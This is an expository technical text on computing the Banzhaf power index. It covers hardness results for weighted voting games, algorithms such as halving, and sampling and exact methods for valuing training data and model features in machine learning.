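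Suppose the numbers add up to an even total M, since an odd total can't be split equally. Let each number be the weight of a player, and add one more player with a single vote. A majority of the M + 1 votes is M/2 + 1, which is the quota. Since votes are whole numbers, the added player has a swing only when the other players in favour hold exactly M/2 votes. Those players and the players against then form two groups with equal sums.

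The numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1 add up to 8 and give the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1]. The added player has a swing when the other members of its coalition hold exactly four votes. Two coalitions do, 3 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it has two swings. The numbers 4, 4 and 2 add up to 10 and give [6; 4, 4, 2, 1]. No group of them adds up to 5, so the added player is a dummy.

A fast test for dummies would therefore solve the partition problem quickly, which would be a major result because partition is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. NP-complete problems include scheduling, packing and route-planning problems, and decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Matsui and Matsui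 (1998) used this construction in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* to prove that calculating the Banzhaf index is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

A single swing proves that a player is not a dummy, and anyone can check it by adding up the votes, but proving that a player is a dummy can be much harder. The proof was simple for Luxembourg in 1958 because all the other countries had an even number of votes, but most sets of weights lack such a simple pattern.

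Deciding whether the largest player has more power than the second largest is also NP-complete. To show this, Matsui and Matsui add two large players to the original ones, one with M + 1 votes and one with M, and again require a majority. The larger player has more power only if some of the original players together hold exactly M/2 votes, because the larger player can then win with them and the other can't. For 3, 2, 2 and 1, the game is [13; 9, 8, 3, 2, 2, 1], and the two large players have 18 and 14 swings. For 4, 4 and 2, it is [16; 11, 10, 4, 4, 2], and they have equal power.

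It is easy to check whether the largest and smallest players have the same power. If they do, so does everyone in between, and whether a coalition wins depends only on how many players it has. Matsui and Matsui prove in their survey that this happens exactly when, for some number k, the k lightest players together reach the quota and the k − 1 heaviest do not. Napel's shareholders with 48, 37 and 15 per cent meet this condition with k = 2, since the two lightest have 52 per cent and the heaviest has less than half.

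### Counting swings, exactly or roughly

In the partition game, the added player's number of swings equals the number of groups that add up to M/2. Calculating the index therefore requires counting all the solutions to the puzzle, not just finding one. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) reports that Prasad and Kelly proved this problem #P-complete in 1990. A fast method for solving it could therefore also count the solutions to NP problems for which even finding one is hard. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is also #P-complete.

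Planning changes to a game appears to be even harder. In 2025, Joanna Kaczmarek and Jörg Rothe showed that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether adding or deleting a limited number of players can change another player's Banzhaf index in a desired direction. NP^PP is a class of problems that combine a search with counting.

An approximation would often be good enough, but the partition game shows that even a rough one is hard to guarantee. Suppose a program always returns an answer within 50 per cent of the true index, for every weighted voting game. It must return exactly 0 for a dummy, because 50 per cent of 0 is 0, and a positive number for any other player. It would therefore identify dummies and so solve the partition problem. The same is true for any error bound below 100 per cent, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee one unless P = NP. If P = NP, such a method exists, by a theorem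 on approximate counting that Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983.

This doesn't contradict the tiny errors Leech reports for the IMF, because he doesn't guarantee similar accuracy for other games. For the last player in [6; 4, 4, 2, 1], Owen's approximation gives an index of 0.13, although the true index is 0. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because it limits the absolute error, not the error relative to the index. A player with one swing among 2^50 coalitions will almost certainly look like a dummy in any sample a computer can draw.

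### Two short lists instead of one long one

When the weights are very large but there are few players, the index can be computed without listing every coalition. Klinz and Woeginger (2005), in *Faster algorithms for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, applied a method that Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni introduced in the 1970s for problems like partition. The method divides the players into two halves and lists the vote totals of the coalitions within each half. The vote total of any coalition in the whole game is the sum of one entry from each list.

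In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], the player with three votes has a swing when the other members of its coalition hold two, three or four votes in total. The other four players form two halves, one with the two-vote players and one with the one-vote players. The possible coalitions in the first half hold 0, 2, 2 and 4 votes, and those in the second hold 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Votes from the first half | Votes needed from the second half | Entries in the second list that fit |
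|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

The player has 10 swings among 16 coalitions, and an absolute index of 5/8.

Sorting the two lists avoids comparing every entry in one with every entry in the other, which would take as long as listing all the coalitions. As the program moves up the first list, the range of entries that fit in the second list moves steadily down. The program only has to track the two ends of that range, and each end passes through the second list once. For each entry in the first list, the number of entries that fit is the number between the two ends.

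The program can also build the lists in sorted order. It starts with a list containing only 0. For each player in the half, it copies the list, adds the player's votes to every number in the copy, and merges the copy with the original. Both lists are in order, so merging them takes one pass.

Forty players can form about 1.1 trillion coalitions, but if they are split into two groups of 20, each group can form only 1,048,576. The method lists the coalitions of each group instead of all 1.1 trillion, and one list is half as long because it leaves out the player whose swings are being counted. In general, for n players, the lists have about 2^(n/2) entries, however large the weights are. This roughly doubles the number of players a computer can handle, but every two extra players still double the work.

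Memory becomes a problem before time does. With 60 players, each list has about a billion entries and takes 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes an entry. For the IMF, each list would have about 4 × 10^28 entries.

Meglicki combined halving with the polynomials of Mann and Shapley, so that coalitions in the same half with equal votes share an entry in the list. The running time is at most proportional to the smaller of n × 2^(n/2) and nq, so one program can handle both a few players with very large weights and many players with small ones. It could not handle an IMF that counted votes in single SDRs, because there would be too many members for halving and too many votes for the list.

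### Long weights in easy games

Long weights don't make every game hard. If many players have the same weight, what matters is how many players of each weight a coalition contains. Suppose a company has 100 shareholders, of whom 10 hold one number of shares and 90 hold another. A coalition can contain from 0 to 10 of the first group and from 0 to 90 of the second, which gives 11 × 91 = 1,001 combinations in place of about 10^30 coalitions. For each combination, a program checks once whether the total reaches the quota and calculates how many coalitions it covers:

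> coalitions with a players from the first group and b from the second = (ways to choose a of the 10) × (ways to choose b of the 90)

The number of digits in the weights affects only the time needed to add them. With n members and k different weights, there are at most (n + 1)^k combinations, which is polynomial in n for fixed k. The UN Security Council has two different weights and 66 combinations. This method saves almost no work for the IMF, because few of its members have equal votes. France and the United Kingdom, with 203,003 votes each, are an exception.

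Games at the opposite extreme can also be easy to compute. Suppose each weight is larger than all the smaller weights put together, as in 8, 4, 2 and 1. Counting the coalitions with fewer than 11 votes starts with the heaviest player. All eight coalitions without the 8 qualify, since they hold at most seven votes. In a coalition with the 8, the other members must hold fewer than three votes, which rules out the 4. The 2 and the 1 can then add 0, 1 or 2 votes, which gives three more coalitions and a total of 11. The program makes one decision for each player and never lists the coalitions. Player i's number of swings is the difference between two such counts with i left out, the coalitions with fewer than q votes minus those with fewer than q − wi.

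The hard games lie between these extremes. They have many different weights, with too many digits for a list to be practical, but the weights are close enough in size that many combinations could add up to the same total.

### What would make a fast method impossible

All these hardness results are conditional on P ≠ NP, because they show that a polynomial-time method for identifying dummies or computing the index would imply P = NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody had proved it by December 2026. That month, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he believed P ≠ NP but saw no good approach to a proof.

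A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out calculating the index in polynomial time, such as n² or n^10. It would not show that the calculation takes exponential time, because a running time such as 2^√n would still be possible. That grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^(n/2). To rule out such running times, researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which says that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of its variables. If so, the partition problem and finding a dummy both take exponential time in the number of players.

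An AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Arguments in older papers that rely on the hypothesis to show that computing the index takes exponential time no longer hold.

The refutation doesn't necessarily give a faster way to calculate the index. Translating a partition problem into 3-SAT adds variables for the digits of the weights and the carries in each addition. With long weights, this can add so many variables that even a much faster method for 3-SAT takes longer than halving. The refutation also concerns deciding whether a solution exists, while calculating the index requires counting solutions. Under a separate hypothesis, counting the solutions of 3-SAT takes exponential time. This hypothesis can be true even though the original one is false, because counting is at least as hard as deciding.

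The unconditional proof for arbitrary value functions doesn't apply to weighted voting games, because their quota and weights already determine which coalitions win.

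## Data valuation and feature attribution, where one coalition can cost a training run

That proof does apply to many games in machine learning, where the players are pieces of data and no list of weights determines how well a coalition does. Finding v(S) for a single coalition can mean training a new model, so the number of evaluations usually matters more than the other arithmetic. Some models have a structure that allows exact computation. For the rest, researchers estimate the Banzhaf value from a sample of coalitions.

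### Examples and features as players

In data valuation, the players are the examples that a model learns from, such as labelled photographs. A coalition S is a subset of the examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on S, measured on other examples. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) use this game to find bad data and also mention paying people for their data. An example's Banzhaf value is its average effect on accuracy, which can be negative because a mislabelled photograph can make the model worse. With 2,000 examples, the number of coalitions has 603 digits.

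In feature attribution, the players are the inputs to a trained model, such as an applicant's age and income in a credit model. Liu and colleagues define v(S) as the model's average output for one applicant when the features in S keep their true values and the rest take random values drawn from the data. Evaluating v(S) requires running the model many times, which usually takes much less computation than training it.

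Data valuation and feature attribution games have no quota or voting weights, so methods that rely on them don't work here. *A Heuristic Approximation Method for the Banzhaf Index for Voting Games*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, describes an older method of this kind, which models the weight of a random coalition of each size with a bell curve. Even in voting games, its average error was 15 per cent for a single weighted game and 30 per cent for rules that combine five.

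The Banzhaf value's lack of efficiency matters less here than when firms share a profit. Wang and Jia point out that accuracy isn't a monetary value, and that finding bad data requires only a ranking of the examples.

A simpler measure, leave-one-out, compares a model's accuracy when trained on all the data with its accuracy when trained without example i. It takes only n + 1 training runs, but it fails when the data contain duplicates, because removing one copy changes nothing. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, duplicated every example in a small dataset. All the leave-one-out values became zero, while most nonzero Banzhaf and Shapley values remained nonzero.

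### How many random coalitions are enough

The simplest way to estimate player i's Banzhaf value is to toss a coin for each of the other players, form a coalition from those who get heads, and record i's marginal contribution. The average over m such coalitions is the estimate. In a voting game each marginal contribution is 0 or 1, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

> probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

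For an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives m = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 coalitions. The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample size is enough for the 27 members of the EU Council and the 191 members of the IMF. The bound is conservative, and about 9,600 coalitions would normally be enough.

Accuracy also lies between 0 and 1, but a marginal contribution to it can be anything from −1 to 1. This doubles the range and quadruples the number of coalitions to about 73,800. Each coalition takes two training runs, one with example i and one without. At a minute per run, meeting the guarantee for a single example would take over three months.

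An error of 0.01 is small for California, whose absolute index was 0.47, but not for Alaska, whose index was 0.023. The estimate is useless for the IMF's 85 per cent rule, under which the United States had an absolute index of 0.000025. A sample of 18,400 coalitions would most likely contain no American swing. The estimate would then be 0 for a member with a veto, and would still be within the guaranteed error of 0.01. An estimate within 10 per cent of the true index would take about 15 million coalitions.

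*What Multichoice Values Cannot See* (2026) compares sampling with exact computation for games where players choose among several levels of participation. For a fixed number of levels, the number of samples needed for a given additive error grows only polynomially with the number of players. An exact deterministic method may have to evaluate every combination of levels except the one in which nobody participates.

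### One sample for every player

Plain sampling needs a separate sample for each player, so valuing 2,000 examples costs 2,000 times as much as valuing one. Wang and Jia avoid this by using the quicker way of computing the Banzhaf value, as a difference between two averages. They toss a coin for every player, evaluate the resulting coalitions, and compute

> estimate for player i = average of v over the sampled coalitions with i − average of v over those without i

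Every evaluation then counts towards every player's estimate, because each coalition either contains the player or doesn't. The number of evaluations needed to keep all n errors below ε grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas plain sampling needs about n times as many.

The method doesn't carry over to the Shapley value, which gives every coalition size the same total weight. Coalitions of size k would have to appear with a frequency proportional to 1/k for the first average and 1/(n − k) for the second. With three or more players, no single sample has both properties.

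Sample reuse can also give badly wrong estimates when the sample is small. Suppose the sample from the three-firm game is the six coalitions with one or two members, which earn 12, 0, 0, 60, 36 and 24. The three that contain firm 3 earn 20 on average and the three that don't earn 24, so the estimate for firm 3 is −4. Its true value is 27, and adding it to a coalition never lowers the profit. The estimate is too low because firms 1 and 2 are each in two of the three coalitions without firm 3 but only one of the three with it, so their contributions raise the average without firm 3 more than the average with it.

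Which estimator is better depends on the game. With m evaluations altogether, the variance of the estimate for player i is about

- 2n/m × the variance of i's marginal contributions, for plain sampling
- 4/m × the variance of v, for sample reuse

If a feature adds nearly the same amount to every coalition, its marginal contributions hardly vary and plain sampling does better than sample reuse. Random variation in training favours sample reuse, because each marginal contribution then includes the noise of two training runs. Even without this noise, Wang and Jia found sample reuse more accurate on a synthetic dataset of ten examples, while Liu and colleagues found it less accurate for feature attribution.

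### Rankings that change from run to run

Neural networks usually start from random weights and learn from random batches of data, so training twice on the same examples gives two different accuracies. Wang and Jia tested how this affects data values on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They calculated the values five times, changing only the random seeds used in training, and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

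| Measure | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.856 |

Leave-one-out did so badly because it compares two training runs, and removing one of many images changes accuracy much less than changing the random seed does.

Wang and Jia also proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin against worst-case noise of all semivalues, the values that satisfy Shapley's axioms except perhaps efficiency. Suppose that example i is more useful than example j by at least τ, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the values v(S) that could stop i from ranking above j, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all coalitions. By their formulas, the Banzhaf value's margin with 20 players is 39 times that of the Shapley value and 512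 times that of leave-one-out. The most damaging noise affects the coalitions with the most weight, and the Banzhaf value gives all coalitions equal weight.

The factor of 512 is less impressive than it sounds, because the safety margin adds up changes over more than half a million coalitions. For any number of players, examples i and j can end up tied if v changes by only τ/2 in j's favour in each coalition that contains just one of them.

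In 2023, Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, objected that the most robust value depends on the kind of noise. In a weighted Banzhaf value, each player joins with probability w instead of 1/2, much as de Raaij and colleagues proposed for county boards. Leave-one-out is the case w = 1. Li and Yu's noise model multiplies together one random factor for each example, which has variance a if the example is absent and b if it is present. If the two factors have covariance c, smaller than both a and b, the most robust choice is

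> w = (a − c)/(a + b − 2c)

The ordinary Banzhaf value is best if a = b. If larger training sets give steadier results, b is smaller than a and the best w is above 1/2.

They then compared rankings across ten random seeds on 20 datasets, most with 1,000 training examples. On 19 of them, some other w gave more consistent rankings than w = 1/2. The table gives the average rank correlations for five of the datasets.

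| Dataset | Best w | Weighted Banzhaf, best w | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 |
| Gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 |
| Letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |
| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |
| Bioresponse | 0 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.122 |

The comparison is biased toward the weighted values, because Li and Yu chose the best of 21 weights after seeing the results. Even so, it shows that Wang and Jia's theorem doesn't guarantee that the ordinary Banzhaf value is the most stable in practice.

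Part of the Banzhaf value's lead over the Shapley value also comes from the estimators. Li and Yu allowed 400,000 evaluations for each value. With 1,000 examples, sample reuse estimates each example's Banzhaf value by comparing the average of about 200,000 evaluations that include the example with the average of about 200,000 that exclude it. Their Shapley estimator adds the examples one at a time in random orders, which gives only about 400 marginal contributions per example. If the noise is independent from one evaluation to the next, it adds about 500 times as much variance to the Shapley estimate as to the Banzhaf estimate.

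A consistent ranking is not necessarily accurate. In Li and Yu's tests on the 2dplanes dataset, w = 0.80 gave the most consistent ranking, but w = 0.05 was best at finding mislabelled examples. Wang and Jia deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of the examples in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued 10 per cent. The Banzhaf value found more of the mislabelled examples than the Shapley value on eight datasets and fewer on four, with one tie. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value scored 0.22, where guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect method 1.

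Another source of instability is the choice of v. A classifier can be scored by its accuracy or by its F1-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier flags. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked examples using each score as v and measured the agreement between the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. On the Titanic passenger data, it was 0.94 for the Banzhaf value and −0.19 for the Shapley value, so the two Shapley rankings tended to contradict each other. The Banzhaf rankings agreed better than the Shapley rankings on seven of eight datasets. The exception was Pol, with 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley.

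*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds that Shapley rankings are particularly sensitive to the scores given to very small training sets, while Banzhaf rankings hardly change. With 2,000 examples, nearly every random coalition has between 930 and 1,070 members, so very small sets have almost no effect on the Banzhaf value. The value therefore measures how useful an example is to a model trained on about half of the data, which may differ from its usefulness to a model trained on all of it.

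### Fitting a linear function

Kernel Banzhaf, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the mistake that sample reuse made with firm 3. It gives every player a number xi and predicts the value of a coalition as

> predicted v(S) = ½ × (sum of xi over players in S) − ½ × (sum of xi over players outside S)

Liu and colleagues proved that the numbers that minimize the sum of squared errors over all 2^n coalitions are the Banzhaf values. Each player is in half of the coalitions that contain a given other player and in half of those that don't. The other players' effects therefore cancel, and the best xi is the average of v over coalitions with player i minus its average over those without. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman published a similar result in 1992, but Liu and colleagues describe it as limited to games like simple games, where v is 0 or 1 and never falls when players join.

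Adding a constant to the prediction improves the fit without changing the xi. For the three firms, the best fit is

> predicted profit = −27 + 51 (if firm 1 is present) + 39 (if firm 2 is present) + 27 (if firm 3 is present)

This explains 80 per cent of the variation in profit between coalitions. It predicts a profit of 63 for firms 1 and 2, which would actually earn 60, but only 90 for all three firms, which would earn 120.

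Kernel Banzhaf fits the function to a sample:

1. Toss a coin for each player to form a coalition, and pair it with the coalition of all the other players.
2. Evaluate v for both.
3. Repeat until the budget of m evaluations is used up, then find the xi that minimize the sum of squared errors over the sample.

The pairing makes a constant unnecessary because the predictions for the two coalitions in a pair are always opposite, so only the difference between their values affects the fit. The six coalitions from the earlier sample form three pairs, which give x1 + x2 − x3 = 60, x1 − x2 + x3 = 36 and −x1 + x2 + x3 = 12.

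| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Banzhaf value | 51 | 39 | 27 |
| Kernel Banzhaf, six coalitions | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| Sample reuse, same six coalitions | 28 | 12 | −4 |

Kernel Banzhaf does much better with the same information because its fit accounts for which other firms are present. Its estimate for each firm is still 3 million too low because the sample doesn't include the coalition of all three, where the extra 12 million appears.

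Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on eight datasets, using models built from decision trees so they could compute the exact values for comparison. Each estimator had 20n evaluations of v, where n is the number of features. The error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values, and the table gives the median of 50 runs.

| Dataset | Features | Plain sampling | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
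|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | under 0.0001 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Because these errors are squared, their square roots are easier to interpret. For TUANDROMD, the square roots are about 3.5 per cent for Kernel Banzhaf, 12 per cent for plain sampling and 24 per cent for sample reuse. Kernel Banzhaf used 4,820 evaluations, although 241 features form about 3.5 × 10^72 coalitions. For Diabetes, by contrast, 160 evaluations are more than half of the 256 needed for an exact calculation.

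The errors of sample reuse are close to 0.05 on every dataset except the smallest, which suggests that the features in these models act almost independently of each other. The squares of the Banzhaf values add up to four times the part of v's variance that the linear function explains. If it explains nearly all of the variance, the formula for the variance of sample reuse gives a relative error of n/m = 1/20, or 0.05. Such games are ideal for Kernel Banzhaf because its error comes only from the part of v that the linear function doesn't explain. Under the IMF's 85 per cent rule, a linear function would explain less than 1 per cent of the variance, so Kernel Banzhaf would hardly improve on sample reuse.

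The same sum of squares shows that the values of training examples are small. Suppose that models trained on random halves of 2,000 examples differ in accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The squared Banzhaf values add up to at most 0.0004, so a typical example has a value below 0.0005 in magnitude. For most examples, an estimate with an error of 0.01 could not show whether the example helps or harms accuracy.

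Kernel Banzhaf is also less useful when v is noisy. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to every evaluation, Kernel Banzhaf kept its lead at low noise levels, but sample reuse caught up at high levels. Plain sampling was the worst at every level they tried.

### Exact values for trees, neighbours and ensembles

Exact computation can be easy when the structure of the model is known. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. If every feature outside the coalition takes its value from a fixed reference input, the coalition determines the result of every test and so reaches exactly one leaf. It reaches a given leaf only if it contains certain features and excludes certain others.

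If a leaf with prediction c requires r features to be present and l to be absent, the contributions to the Banzhaf values are

> c/2^(r+l−1) for each required feature, −c/2^(r+l−1) for each excluded feature, and 0 for every other feature

A required feature makes the difference only when the other r + l − 1 conditions hold, which has probability 1/2^(r+l−1). Suppose a tree predicts 20 without feature A, 40 with A but not B, and 80 with both. A's value is 80/2 + 40/2 − 20 = 40, and B's is 80/2 − 40/2 = 20. The program only has to go through the leaves, and for a model with several trees it adds up the results. Adam Karczmarz and colleagues published an efficient exact method for trees in 2022, and Liu and colleagues used it to check their estimates. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula that also covers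 the Shapley value and groups of features.

A comparable method exists for valuing the training examples of nearest-neighbour classifiers. Such a classifier labels a new example by a majority vote of the labels of the k closest training examples. Zhang and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if the k members of S closest to a test example give the right label, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 1, only the closest member of S matters. In an example with three training points, ordered from nearest to farthest, the first and third have the right label and the second has the wrong one. Adding the first changes the result from wrong to right unless S contains only the third, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. Adding the second changes the result from right to wrong only when S contains just the third, so its value is −1/4. Adding the third changes the result from wrong to right only when S is empty, so its value is 1/4.

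A training example far from the test example almost never changes the vote. With k = 5, the 50th closest can change it only if at most four of the 49 closer ones are present, and the chance of that is about one in 2.4 billion. When Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled training examples far from the test examples, the original training examples kept their Banzhaf values, but their total Shapley value fell by more than 25 per cent.

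The algorithm sorts the training examples by distance. For each example, it combines a table of coalitions of closer examples, grouped by size and vote balance, with similar tables for the more distant ones. These tables extend the lists of vote totals used for the Electoral College, and the idea of combining tables from the two sides of a player came from Uno's work on voting games. The running time for all n examples is O(nk²), so for a fixed k it is roughly proportional to the size of the dataset.

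Some nearest-neighbour classifiers give closer neighbours more weight. Computing the Banzhaf value for these is #P-hard in general, but Zhang and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial method that takes O(Wkn²) time, where W is the largest possible total weight of k neighbours. With one test example and a ten-hour limit, the weighted method handled 10,000 training examples and the unweighted method handled a million, while listing every coalition failed with 30. A program has to repeat the calculation for each test example and average the results.

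Other methods were better than exact Banzhaf values at finding labels that Zhang and colleagues had randomly changed. One was a version of the Shapley value based on the share of neighbours with the right label. But many of the wrong labels made little difference to predictions, and changing the labels of the examples with the lowest exact Banzhaf values improved accuracy more quickly.

The groups of classifiers that Sarpe and colleagues study also allow exact computation. A classifier's effect depends on how many votes the leading labels have and how many of them are tied, so it is enough to count coalitions by these two numbers. For a maximum of h votes, each wrong label gets a factor A + Bt, where A is the number of ways it can get fewer than h votes and B is the number of ways it can get exactly h. Suppose two classifiers vote for one wrong label and one votes for another. For h = 1 the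 product is

> (1 + 2t)(1 + t) = 1 + 3t + 2t²

In three coalitions of these classifiers, a single label leads with one vote, and in two coalitions both labels tie with one vote each. Computing all the exact values takes time proportional to the number of classifiers and the square of the number of labels.

### Combining a model of v with sampling

The exact method for trees also helps with games that have no such structure. Thies and colleagues evaluate v on a sample of coalitions and train a tree model to predict v from the list of players present. They compute the exact values for this substitute game and then estimate the difference that remains:

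> Banzhaf value for v = exact Banzhaf value for the substitute + estimated Banzhaf value for (v − substitute)

They use sample reuse for the last term. The variance of the resulting estimate is proportional to the variance of the sampled game, so a substitute that explains 99 per cent of the variance of v cuts the typical error by a factor of about ten. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* had introduced this combination in 2025 for the values of single players.

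Thies and colleagues extend the method to interactions, which measure what players contribute jointly. The interaction of two players in a coalition is the marginal contribution of the pair minus their separate marginal contributions. Firms 1 and 2 have an interaction of 60 − 12 − 0 = 48 without firm 3 and 120 − 36 − 24 = 60 with it, for an average of 54. Across 54 datasets, the method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the previous best estimators of interactions. The correction term reliably improves estimates for single players, but for interactions it can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

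*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that all these estimators in effect subtract a simplified version of v, and that their error comes mainly from what remains. Sample reuse subtracts only two averages, one for coalitions with the player and one for those without. Kernel Banzhaf subtracts a linear function, and the tree method subtracts the predictions of a tree model.

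The size of the error also depends on how often the program samples each coalition, and equal probabilities aren't always best. The team's method, EASE, uses some of its evaluations for a first sample, from which it learns a simplified version of v and finds where that version is least accurate. It then samples those kinds of coalition more often and gives each result less weight to compensate. With the same number of evaluations, EASE had lower errors than existing estimators for a range of values that includes the Shapley value. The theory behind it requires a number of evaluations that grows slightly faster than n, which still means thousands of training runs for 2,000 training examples.
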